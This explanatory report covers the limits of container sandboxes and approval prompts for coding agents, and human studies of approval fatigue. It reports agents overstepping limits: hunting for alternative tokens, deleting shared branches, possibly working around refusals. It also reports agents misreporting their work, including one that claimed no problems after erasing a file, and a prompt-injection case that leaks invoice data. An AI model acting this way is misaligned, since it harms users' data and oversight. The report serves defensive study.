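# Limits of container sandboxing and confirmation prompts for coding agents with shell access

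## Coding agents, shell access and the two safeguards

A coding agent is a language model inside a program that lets it read and edit files and run shell commands to do software work. Developers use the shell, a text interface, to start programs, move files, install packages and manage remote machines, so an agent with shell access can do most of what a developer does at a keyboard. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two examples. Both can run on the developer's computer, where private files and logins are stored.

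Coding agents with shell access usually have two safeguards, approval prompts and sandboxes. An approval prompt is a dialog where the user allows or refuses one action before the agent takes it. A sandbox is a boundary outside the model that limits which files, processes and network addresses a program can reach. Containers, which many developers already use to package and run software, are one kind of sandbox.

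### The working cycle

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when a surrounding program treats some of that text as requests, carries them out and returns the results. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to the failing tests in `auth.ts`. In the first turn, the model requests the command `npm test`, which runs the test suite of a JavaScript project. The program runs it and returns three failures. The model then requests the contents of the source file and its test file. In the third turn, it edits the source and requests `npm test` again, and all three tests pass. The loop ends when the model writes a closing message that contains no request.

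Larger jobs chain dozens of requests to run commands. Both safeguards apply after the model makes a request. The confirmation prompt holds the command until the user answers, and the sandbox confines it while it runs. If the user refuses a command, the program returns the refusal to the model as the result of that step. The model then typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed, so the task may well continue after a refusal.

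The operating system does not distinguish the model's commands from the user's. A command started by the agent program runs under the account of the person who started the program, and every further process the command starts inherits that account. The account determines their access to files, stored logins and the network. Anthropic writes in its guide to how Claude Code works, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too."

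A coding agent with shell access can reach a lot on a working developer's machine. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from NVIDIA's AI red team (staff who attack AI systems to find their weaknesses), mentions files of access tokens inside the project folder and the `.ssh` directory, which holds keys to other machines. Some damage is easy to reverse. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so the user can undo the edit. However, it saves no such copy of a remote database, and a message sent to an outside server cannot be recalled.

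### Four causes of harm

In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* distinguished four reasons why an agent might do something dangerous.

An overeager action is a harmful step that an agent takes while trying to help and that goes beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents. In one case adapted from the log, an agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, without asking, began to search environment variables and configuration files for other tokens it could use. In another, a user asked an agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a project's code), and the agent issued a command to delete the copies on the shared server.

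An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how far an action's effects extend, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy or somebody else's branch for its own. Such mistakes are hard to tell apart from overeagerness. When a user said "cancel my job", an agent looked through the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent was trying to help, but it may have picked the wrong job.

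Prompt injection is text in a file, web page or tool result that diverts the agent from the user's task, usually to an attacker's. The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote in that post that it did not see this in practice, though it checks every model for it before release.

Anthropic's position is that blocking the action is the right defence in all four cases. That is true for a check that reviews actions one at a time, but a sandbox needs different restrictions for different causes. An overeager or mistaken agent tends to use access that the user gave it for good reason. A developer's ordinary login is enough to delete branches on a shared server, and a sandbox that leaves the login usable will not prevent the deletion. Injected instructions often serve an outsider who needs to get data off the machine, so network limits are more effective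 against them.

The published advice reflects this difference. NVIDIA's red team treats prompt injection as the primary threat and leaves harm from a tool's inaccurate output to the user. Anthropic tuned its own check on actions to overeager behaviour and honest mistakes, because it had examples of those from internal testing. The two sets of recommendations mostly address different problems.

### Permission and isolation

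An approval prompt controls whether an action runs, while a sandbox limits what the action can reach once it runs. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* explicitly makes this distinction, and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* makes it too, using the terms "approval policy" and "sandbox mode".

A confirmation prompt appears before a command runs, when the user has little more to judge by than the command's text. The operating system applies the sandbox to the running process, so the limit holds even if an allowed command does more than its name suggests, as Anthropic notes in its sandboxing documentation. This matters because, according to NVIDIA, the agent program can inspect a command before it starts but cannot see or stop what follows once that command hands control to another process.

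A confirmation prompt is better suited than a sandbox to catching actions the user didn't intend. The user can recognise that "old branches" meant the ones on the laptop. A sandbox's rules cover only paths and addresses, so they apply to a deletion inside the project folder in the same way whether or not the user wanted it.

In practice, each safeguard affects the other. Answering many prompts in a row causes approval fatigue, a decline in attention, and a sandbox lets developers prompt less often. Claude Code has a setting that runs sandboxed commands without a prompt, on the grounds that the sandbox contains them. An approval can also let an agent act outside the sandbox. OpenAI (2026), describing how it runs Codex internally, says the approval policy determines when the agent must ask, such as when it needs to do something outside the sandbox. Once approved, that action has wider access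 than the sandbox would have allowed.

Users can also reduce the number of approval prompts directly. An allow rule is a saved setting that lets a class of commands run without a prompt, and bypass mode lets the agent act without approval prompts. Anthropic tells users to run bypass mode only inside a boundary that encloses the whole agent program, because nothing else protects the machine in that mode.

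By default, Codex runs on a developer's machine in a sandbox that blocks network access and limits writes to the active project, and it asks for permission when it needs more access. Claude Code's sandbox for shell commands is off until the user turns it on. Recent versions of Claude Code start interactive sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. Users can switch to Manual mode, in which Anthropic says the program asks before most file edits, shell commands and network requests.

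### Containers, command sandboxes and microVMs

All three kinds of sandbox in this section depend on a kernel, the core of an operating system, which starts programs and handles their requests for files, memory and network connections. A container is a group of processes that has its own view of files, users and the network but shares the host's kernel. The host is the machine that runs the sandbox and holds the user's own files and accounts. Linux builds a container from a few separate features.

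Namespaces determine which system resources a process in a container can see. The Linux man-pages' *namespaces(7)* defines a namespace as a wrapper around a global system resource that makes the processes inside it appear to have their own isolated instance. A process that lists the running programs sees only those in its own container. If it looks for the developer's `.ssh` directory, the lookup fails because that path does not exist in the container's file system.

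According to Red Hat, the kernel uses control groups to monitor and restrict resources among a group of processes, while namespaces determine what a process can see. A control group can keep a runaway test from using up all the memory, but it doesn't hide files. Docker, the best-known container software, creates both namespaces and control groups whenever a user starts a container.

A container can also run with dropped privileges. Linux splits the powers of the administrator account into separate capabilities, such as reconfiguring the network or loading code into the kernel. If a container runs without some or all of these capabilities, even a process with administrator status inside it cannot use the missing ones.

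The container still shares the host's kernel, which handles the system calls (requests to the kernel) made by programs inside the container. Anthropic points out in its guide to secure deployment that a flaw in that kernel could let code escape. A program called gVisor reduces this risk by sitting between the container and the kernel and answering most system calls itself.

A command sandbox is a set of restrictions that the operating system applies to the agent's shell commands, but not to the whole agent program. Claude Code's version uses the Seatbelt framework on macOS and, on Linux, a tool called bubblewrap, which relies on namespaces just as containers do. As in a container, the sandboxed commands use the host's kernel. A developer who puts a coding agent in a container normally puts the entire program there, but with the command sandbox, the agent's own file tools, its hooks (commands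 that the agent program runs automatically at set points) and the local helper programs that connect it to other services stay outside.

Containers and Claude Code's command sandbox also start with different access. A container starts with only the files in its own image, and the user adds folders from the host one by one. The sandbox starts with the user's real disk and removes permissions. A command in the sandbox can therefore still read a directory that nobody thought about, while a command in a container can't.

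A microVM is a small virtual machine with its own kernel, separated from the host by a hypervisor, the software that divides the hardware among virtual machines. An attacker who takes over the guest through a flaw in its kernel still has to get past the hypervisor. The overhead can be small. According to Anthropic's guide, Firecracker, a program that runs microVMs, has a start-up time under 125 milliseconds and uses less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic also cautions that virtual machines are not automatically more secure than gVisor, because their security depends on the hypervisor and on the code that imitates hardware devices.

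### One test run in four arrangements

Suppose the agent proposes running `npm test` in a project folder inside the developer's home directory. The folder holds a `.env` file with an access token for an outside service. SSH keys and cloud credentials are stored elsewhere in the home directory. These tests are harmless, but the question is what harmful ones could read or change.

When an approval prompt is the only safeguard and the developer approves the command, the test process runs with the full permissions of the developer's account. It can read the project, the SSH keys, the cloud credentials and any token in the environment variables (named values that a shell passes to the programs it starts). It can change any file the developer can change and contact any address the computer can reach, including other machines on the office network. The University of Vermont's *Claude Code Permissions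 & Sandboxing* warns that, after an approval, Claude Code can reach protected university data and authentication keys on the computer.

Now the developer turns on Claude Code's command sandbox with its default settings. The tests can write to the project folder and a temporary directory, but the sandbox blocks writes to certain project files from which Claude Code loads settings and code. Sandboxed commands can still read nearly the entire disk. An earlier edition of the documentation, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, lists `~/.aws/credentials` and `~/.ssh/` as readable until the user blocks them. Tokens in environment variables stay visible too. The list of permitted network destinations starts empty, and in Manual mode the first connection to a new destination waits for the user's decision, so the tests can read the keys but have no open route for sending them anywhere.

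The sandbox sends all network traffic through a proxy. Most database drivers do not use the proxy, so they cannot connect even to a permitted host. A test suite that needs a database may fail just because of this, which gives its owner a reason to run it outside the sandbox.

A development container holds a programmer's tools, with the project folder mounted from the host. Tests run inside it can read the container's own files and the project, including its `.env` file. The host's home directory and its SSH keys are absent unless someone mounted the directory or copied the keys in. The agent's own login is usually in the container too, and OpenAI warns that if Codex runs there without its inner sandbox, a malicious project can steal anything available inside, including Codex credentials. Network access depends on how the owner configured the container. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish example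 containers with a firewall that allows connections only to listed destinations.

A microVM given the same folder and login as a container exposes the same files and keys. Its separate kernel changes what a hostile program would have to break to reach the rest of the host, but it doesn't protect what the user has already shared. To protect a key, Anthropic recommends a proxy outside the boundary that adds the key to outgoing requests, so that nothing inside ever holds it. Anthropic describes a Firecracker virtual machine with no external network interface, whose traffic all passes through such a proxy, and a container with no network of its own and a single connection to a proxy on the host. Both keep the key equally safe from a test that searches for it, because the proxy holds the key outside the boundary.

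### Residual risk

Residual risk is the harm that remains possible when a safeguard works as designed. It does not include harm from a misconfigured safeguard, which has a separate remedy.

If a Linux machine lacks a package that the command sandbox needs, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox, even if the developer believes it is active. One setting makes the program exit at startup instead. An allow rule that covers every shell command is an equivalent fault, because the user then gets no confirmation prompts. In both cases, someone can correct the configuration and continue the same work.

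Some risk remains even in a carefully configured development container. Anthropic warns that any setup with outbound network access can leak data the agent can read, and that any setup with a writable project folder allows changes to the code in it. A hostile test could therefore alter source files that the developer will later ship, or send the token in `.env` to a permitted destination. The developer could make the folder read-only and cut the network, but then the agent could not do most of its job. The model's provider also receives the user's prompts and the files the agent reads, with or without a sandbox.

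Default settings blur the distinction somewhat. The command sandbox leaves SSH keys readable by default. The documentation describes this behavior, so it is not a malfunction, but adding one setting would block access to the keys. Residual risk therefore seems best treated as a property of a particular configuration, and a claim about how safe "the sandbox" is needs to specify the settings.

Docker lists kernel security and loopholes in a container's configuration as separate areas to review. An owner can close a loophole by changing the configuration, but can't remove an undiscovered kernel bug that way. For practical purposes, the chance of such a bug is part of the residual risk of any sandbox that shares the host's kernel.

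An approval prompt relies on the user's judgment rather than on the kernel. The remaining risk is that the user may read an accurate prompt for a harmful command and approve it anyway.

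## How often people catch a dangerous command

Anthropic estimated that people blocked 13.6% of dangerous commands when shown the command's text, while the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 89%. The figures come from *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), a post announcing that new sessions on several subscription plans would start in auto mode.

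### The planted command

Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one ordinary approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of its usual text, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

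Of the 1,053 testers, 143 blocked the command. The classifier, run on the same commands, blocked 937. Anthropic also reported that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed.

Testers blocked 143 commands and the classifier allowed 6 of them, so both blocked the other 137. Subtracting 800 from the classifier's 937 gives the same number. Neither blocked the remaining 110 commands.

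| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command runs only when both the person and the classifier allow it, the two checks together block 943 commands, or 89.6%. That is about half a percentage point more than the classifier blocks alone (89.0%) and 76 points more than the person blocks alone.

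The person adds so little partly because testers tended to miss the same commands as the classifier. They caught 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed (about 5%), compared with about 15% of the commands that it blocked. If the two sets of mistakes had been unrelated, testers would have caught roughly 16 of the 116. The 5% is imprecise because six is a small count, but the person would have added little even with 16 catches, since the combined rate would still have been only 90.5%.

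Testers blocked about 17% of the planted commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The drop may be due to approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Testers who clicked quickly may have been more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt, which would explain part of the drop. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor randomized the planted command's position.

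### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's post also reports that Claude Code users accept 97% of approval prompts. In March 2026, the company reported 93%. It sees the high rate as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

Approval rates alone reveal little about how often people catch harmful commands. If 10 out of 1,000 prompts are for harmful commands, a perfect reviewer rejects those 10 and approves the other 99%, while someone who never reads the prompts approves 100%. Real users, at 97%, approve less often than the perfect reviewer in this example. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret because it could come from users paying less attention, models proposing fewer bad commands, or a change in which users still see prompts.

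A planted command avoids this problem because the researchers know it should be rejected, so every approval is a mistake regardless of the other commands in the session. This makes the 13.6% much stronger evidence about human review than the 97%.

Someone who rejected prompts at random would still catch a few dangerous commands, so it helps to know how often people reject ordinary ones. Claude Code users reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected ordinary prompts at a similar rate, their 13.6% rejection rate for dangerous commands reflects some attention to the danger, but the 5% rate late in a session is barely above the rate for ordinary prompts. The comparison is rough because the testers and the Claude Code users are different groups.

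Users are much more willing to reject plans than commands. According to Anthropic, they reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval before starting work, so they do not approve everything they are shown. Unlike a command prompt, though, a plan comes at a natural pause and describes the work in ordinary language, and rejecting it is a normal way to ask for changes.

Developers' accounts suggest that many of those rejections have little to do with safety. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they intervene in an agent's work. The most common reason, which 65% chose, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, while 34% chose a risky or destructive command. The 39% is therefore evidence that people engage with plans, but not that they would notice a dangerous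 step in one. Testing that would require planting a dangerous step, as in the command study.

### Habituation

People respond less to a stimulus as it is repeated, which psychologists call habituation. Researchers documented this effect with computer security warnings long before coding agents existed, and it probably explains much of approval fatigue.

The brain's response to a repeated warning can weaken quickly. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues showed people security warnings while measuring their brain activity with functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood flow. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and fell further with later exposures.

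In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues followed people for longer. They explain habituation as an automatic comparison in the brain. When people first see a warning, they form a mental model of it. If a later warning resembles the model, they rely on the model and give the warning itself less attention. For an approval prompt, this would mean that a developer responds to the familiar dialog without taking in the new command inside it.

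The first experiment combined brain imaging with eye tracking over a five-day working week. Attention to the warnings fell over the week and only partly recovered between one day and the next. The second experiment followed people outside the laboratory for three weeks as they installed apps on their phones and saw privacy warnings. They heeded the warnings substantially less often as the weeks passed.

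Vance and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment that is especially similar to Anthropic's. In 2013, Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog repeatedly in quick succession, then changed its contents. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. The near match with 13.6% is a coincidence, since the tasks and the people were different, but both studies put something new in a familiar dialog and found that most people missed it. A follow-up in 2014 found that showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed the change to about a third.

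Vance and colleagues criticise laboratory studies of this kind for showing people far more warnings than they would normally see. This objection is fair for web browsers, where security warnings are rare, but much weaker for coding agents. Anthropic writes that approval prompts require developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, so a rapid series of near-identical dialogs models their work fairly realistically.

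Changing how a warning looks slows habituation. Both research groups tested "polymorphic" warnings, which look different each time. The versions in the 2018 study added a symbol, turned the background red, or made the warning jiggle or zoom. In the phone experiment, people who saw the varied warnings still heeded them at a high rate after three weeks. BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018) puts the benefit of such small changes at 20 percent. It is uncertain whether this benefit would carry over to approval prompts, because a phone user may install only a few apps in a week, whereas a coding agent can trigger enough prompts to show the user every variation in a few minutes.

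People stop reading prompts partly out of habituation and partly because reading takes time. In an experiment by Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, 2026), people took a median of 16.3 seconds to decide on a conventional approval prompt. At that pace, 100 prompts would take about 27 minutes. A developer interviewed by Salerno, Gao and colleagues (*Let the Agent Do It?*, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which is a shorter interval than the median decision time in Hossain's experiment. Some developers turn the prompts off altogether. According to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), they accept the risk because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

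### Warnings that people heed

People do not ignore every security message. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied 25.4 million warnings shown during normal browsing, using data that Chrome and Firefox collected from consenting users in May and June 2013. For each type of warning, they calculated the click-through rate, the share of warnings that users dismissed to continue to the site.

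Click-through rates for malware and phishing warnings in Firefox and Chrome ranged from 9% to 23%. The rates were higher for SSL warnings, which appear when the browser cannot verify a site's identity. Firefox users clicked through 33% of those warnings, and Chrome users clicked through 70.2%.

The gap between the browsers suggests that design matters. Firefox required three clicks to get past an SSL warning and by default did not show it again for the same certificate. Chrome required one click and showed the warning every time. The study did not isolate the effects of these differences, and the two browsers may attract different users. But Akhawe and Felt found that people paid less attention to warnings they saw more often.

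The accuracy of warnings probably matters too. Almost every malware or phishing warning was correct, but SSL warnings often came from a harmless fault, such as a badly configured server, so people had more reason to expect a false alarm. By that measure, approval prompts are much worse than even SSL warnings, because an agent in Manual mode asks about most shell commands whether or not anything is wrong. Developers can therefore infer almost nothing about danger from the appearance of a prompt and have to look for it in the command itself.

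Akhawe and Felt measured click-through rates for SSL warnings well below 90% in ordinary use of Firefox and Chrome. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) nevertheless write, in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, that users click through more than 90% of these warnings without reading them. They cite a study of how professional security analysts view alarms. A 2009 laboratory study by Sunshine and colleagues did record rates of 90% or more for Firefox 2 and Internet Explorer 7.

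Technical skill does not seem to protect people. Akhawe and Felt found signs that more skilled users ignored browser warnings more often, although their only measure of skill was whether someone used a pre-release version of the browser. Similarly, Wu and colleagues found that 70% of developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and approve more actions, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how long and how often people had used agents.

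### How far the 13.6% can be trusted

The testers in Anthropic's study would have lost nothing of their own if a command had wiped the test environment. Akhawe and Felt describe a laboratory study of browser warnings by Sotirakopoulos and colleagues in which over 40% of participants said the setting had led them to click through, either because they felt safe there or because they wanted to finish the task. Both reasons could easily apply to paid testers.

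The browser studies give some idea of the size of the error. In two laboratory studies, 20% to 45% of people heeded Firefox's SSL warnings. In the field, 67% heeded a similar but not identical warning. Nobody has established a comparable correction for shell commands. But if real developers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still catch only about 41%, less than half the classifier's rate.

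Other features of the study may have made people look better at catching dangerous commands than they are. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, and the planted command was clearly dangerous. Many harmful commands look reasonable, such as the deletion of old branches recorded in Anthropic's incident log. On the other hand, the testers were working on somebody else's project, so they had less context than a developer who wrote the request and knows what it meant. It is hard to say which effect is larger.

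Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it built the classifier, paid for the study and used the findings to justify a new default in its product. The post does not list the planted commands, describe the testers' programming experience or give figures for harmless commands in the study. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, so the 89% means little without a false-alarm rate, which Anthropic measured separately on other data.

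No outside group appears to have repeated the experiment. Two independent studies from 2026 are fairly similar, although neither involved shell commands. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People in one group approved or refused each action. Hossain and colleagues gave volunteers 12 requests involving email, documents and purchasing, half of them malicious.

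| Study | People who reviewed every request | Harmful or unauthorised requests | Share refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Yan | 34 people outside software | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |

People did far better in the two independent studies. One plausible reason is that bad requests were common in them, so participants had more reason to expect another than a tester who had approved 50 harmless commands. The sessions were also short, and Yan described every action in plain language. Because the studies differ in all these ways, it is unclear which difference explains the better results. Using a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's conditions, with many prompts and very few dangerous ones.

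Refusals in Yan's study also varied widely between actions, which an average doesn't show. Only 4 of the 34 people refused to let the agent make an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but 27 refused to let it post publicly that the user was travelling. People were much better at stopping an action that looked intrusive than one that looked helpful. Anthropic's 13.6% might therefore have been much higher or lower with a different set of planted commands.

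### Careful reviewers

An average also gives little information about the most attentive people. In March 2026, Anthropic conceded that for someone who carefully reviews every action, moving to the classifier is "arguably a regression". The August study did not report results for careful reviewers separately, so it does not contradict this.

In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read approval prompts carefully, and 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But 20.6% said they approve by default, and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. Anthropic's testers caught only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, far fewer than they should have if about half of them had read their prompts carefully. Either the testers were less careful than working developers, or people overestimate their own attention.

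Developers who review code carefully don't reliably review an agent's actions carefully. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, Wu and colleagues found that 61% often approve at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant. However, developers who inspect diffs, the line-by-line record of what changed in a file, were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action without close review, including destructive commands. All of these data are self-reported, so the true rates could well be higher.

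### Could people do better?

Wang and colleagues found that 15 of the 21 agent systems they examined ask users to approve actions as they arise. They accept that these prompts wear people out, but disagree that a model should make the decisions instead. Their main argument is that only users know what they intended. A request such as "fix this bug" leaves out much of what the user would or would not accept, and a better model cannot recover information that nobody gave it. They cite as a precedent browser warnings, which designers improved after early versions failed.

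This is a good reason to keep people involved in decisions that depend on intent, but it does not show that a person will use that knowledge at the fiftieth prompt of a session. The only direct measure here of what people add is the 6 commands that testers caught and the classifier missed. The testers had little private knowledge of the project, so a study of developers working on their own code might find that people add more.

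*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) reports a simulation in which each prompt made the next approval more likely. Reducing the number of prompts helped only if the remaining ones were those that mattered. The strength of this fatigue was an assumption, so the result shows how fatigue could affect approvals but doesn't measure how people behave.

In Yan's experiment with real people, one group set rules for four kinds of action before the day began, choosing whether the agent could go ahead, had to ask or must never act. They mostly chose "ask", and they saw 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for the people who reviewed everything. Yet when a prompt for an unauthorised action appeared, they approved it 66.8% of the time, against 40.3% in the other group. The comparison is imperfect, because people in the rules group saw only the actions their own rules sent to them, and Yan recruited some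 of that group later. It at least shows that people who see fewer prompts do not necessarily read each one more carefully.

Giving people better information looks more promising. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people with the conventional prompt approved 55% of the malicious requests. Those who saw the user's original restriction, the relevant history and a plain statement of what the action would do approved 24.2%. The second group also took about twice as long over each decision, with a median of 33.2 seconds, and refused slightly more of the harmless requests. A developer could spend that long on a few important decisions a day, but 100 prompts would take about 55 minutes.

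## What approval prompts show and what commands do

Most approval prompts for shell commands show the command but give little information about which files it will change, so a developer can read a prompt carefully and still not know enough to judge the command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* identifies this problem in 290 public reports about coding agents that damaged, deleted or leaked files, or had flaws that could let them do so.

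### The 290 reports

The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026. The researchers took 205 from GitHub issues and the rest from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the US National Vulnerability Database (11). The reports cover 13 agent programs, most often Claude Code (97) and Codex (61). The researchers excluded duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly requested the destructive action.

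Of the 290 reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 demonstrate an attack, and 83 describe a flaw without showing that it caused harm. The researchers developed their categories by analysing 100 reports by hand. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its labels manually. One report could have several causes.

| Cause | Reports |
| --- | --- |
| The model, for example a wrong action or an ignored instruction | 168 |
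| The agent program's safeguards | 218 |
| User review | 105 |
| – the user had turned on automatic approval | 80 |
| – the prompt was uninformative | 31 |

The last two rows add up to 111, so at least six of the 105 reports involved both problems. Automatic approval was more common, and in those cases nobody reviewed the command. The researchers think uninformative prompts contribute to automatic approval by giving users another reason to turn prompts off.

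People post about a deleted folder but not about the thousands of commands that worked, so 105 out of 290 doesn't mean that user review fails 36% of the time. The 31 could also be too low, since someone who approved a harmful command may blame the agent without mentioning what the prompt showed.

Users can't rely on the agent's own account of its work in place of a better approval prompt. In 68% of the reports that recorded how the agent reacted, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In one case, an agent erased a file and then said there had been no problems.

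### What a command line leaves out

A command names a program and passes it instructions, but the effects depend on the code that runs. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks like a routine installation step, but it runs whatever Python code is in `setup.py`, so approving the command authorises all of that code. The prompt looks the same whether the file copies a few documents or deletes a folder.

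Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy a project, and the agent proposes `make clean`. The program `make` looks up the word "clean" in a file called `Makefile` and runs the commands listed there. In this project, the entry runs a short script with two commands:

```
rm -rf build
rm -f *.bak
```

The first command deletes the `build` folder, which the developer can easily regenerate. The second deletes every file in the project's main folder whose name ends in `.bak`. The developer keeps design notes in `notes.bak` and has no other copy of them.

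The prompt shows only `make clean`. To learn that this command deletes `notes.bak`, the developer would have to open the `Makefile`, read the script it calls, and remember that `notes.bak` exists. The script's author assumed that `.bak` files were disposable, and the agent chose the usual command for the job, so no one acted maliciously. A description of the effects, such as "deletes `build/` and `notes.bak`", would have fit in the prompt.

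A user can check a two-line script by reading it before approving the command. But a software build may run code from many outside packages, and some programs come only in compiled form, without source code. Checking these before every approval would take longer than doing the task by hand.

Even a command with nothing hidden in it can be hard to read. In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` and deleted the user's home directory instead, because the shell treats an unquoted `~` as shorthand for that directory. Long commands are also hard to read. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in one file, it proposed a command that also checked whether the file existed and searched for the result afterwards. The longest command it wrote in their tests was 330 characters.

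Sometimes a user can't judge a request without knowing what the agent did in an earlier step. Hossain and colleagues describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

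### What developers go by

Salerno and colleagues asked developers why they approve commands despite these gaps. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then used the interviews to design their survey of 115 people (107 for the questions about permissions). The sample came from professional contacts and online communities, so it may not represent developers in general.

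Respondents mostly judge a request by its likely effects. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear limits. Requests to delete files made 69.2% of respondents less willing, and requests that fit the task poorly made 67.3% less willing. These criteria are sensible, but a command line often gives too little information to apply them. For example, `make clean` fits the task of tidying a project, and its name suggests a limited effect. Checking the file named in a request, as 31.8% of respondents do, would not help here because the command doesn't name `notes.bak`.

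Other reasons have little to do with the command itself. One is habituation. An interviewee who had been seeing similar requests for a while said, "I stopped caring". Another interviewee, with three hours left to deliver some work, said he would read nothing and test the result afterwards.

In the survey, 82.2% also said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment, such as a sandbox. This is reasonable for files outside the sandbox, but the agent normally needs to write to the project folder, where `notes.bak` is stored.

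Many developers rely on checking the agent's work later. In total, 73.9% said they manually review its changes, and 52.3% said they check the result once it has finished. These checks work well for catching a bad edit that can be reversed, but they are much less useful when a file has no backup. The 290 reports suggest that this is a common problem. Of those that recorded whether the user could recover, 40% involved permanent loss, either partial or total.

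### What a refusal covers

A refusal, like an approval, applies to one proposed action, while the user may have a broader outcome in mind. One interviewee was debugging with Codex in a mode that was supposed to ask for permission. After the interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed it had found a way around the refusals.

Salerno and colleagues caution that an agent that continues after a refusal has not necessarily bypassed it, since the alternative it tries may be acceptable. In this case, the interviewee could not tell whether the alternative was acceptable and had no easy way to check. The account is one person's recollection, so it is weak evidence about how often agents overstep a refusal.

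The researchers suggest that tools should let users distinguish between refusing an action and ruling out an approach. An agent told "do not read my password file" may still get a password elsewhere, which "do not attempt anything that needs my password" would forbid. Current prompts usually record only the narrower refusal. The broader one would be harder to enforce, since the program would have to recognise every action that serves the forbidden purpose.

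### How one click becomes a standing permission

Approvals can easily become broader than the user intended. Many prompts offer an option such as "don't ask again". If the user selects it, the agent program saves an allow rule, often as a pattern based on the command's text.

The right pattern is hard to choose. For the one-word edit described above, Codex offered to stop asking about `sed -i`, a command that edits files in place. That rule would cover any such edit, although the user had reviewed only one. A rule that matched only the full text of the command would be safer but almost useless, because the agent is unlikely to write the same long command again.

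Even a narrow rule can come to permit more over time. If a developer permanently allows `make clean` and a colleague later adds a command to the Makefile's `clean` target, the new command will run without a prompt because the rule only matches the text `make clean`, which hasn't changed.

The same problem affects tools that agents use through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services and programs. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes a user who permanently allows a file-search tool while the agent looks for prices in a sales folder. The agent can later use the same tool to search the home directory without asking. Some programs let users save such a permission for one project only, but while the agent works on that project, the permission still doesn't limit which files the tool can search.

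Permissions also tend to accumulate. Wang and colleagues note that each "always allow" click widens what an agent may do, and that none of the 21 systems they examined has a principled way to narrow it again. Salerno and colleagues add that users may approve requests repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so a program that learns from these approvals could mistake them for preferences.

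### How common broad permissions are

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually created an allow rule for shell commands, according to data Anthropic published. Anthropic also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters, programs such as Python and Node that run whatever code they receive. It considers the interpreter rules essentially equivalent to allowing any command, since an agent can write a Python program to do almost anything it could do in the shell.

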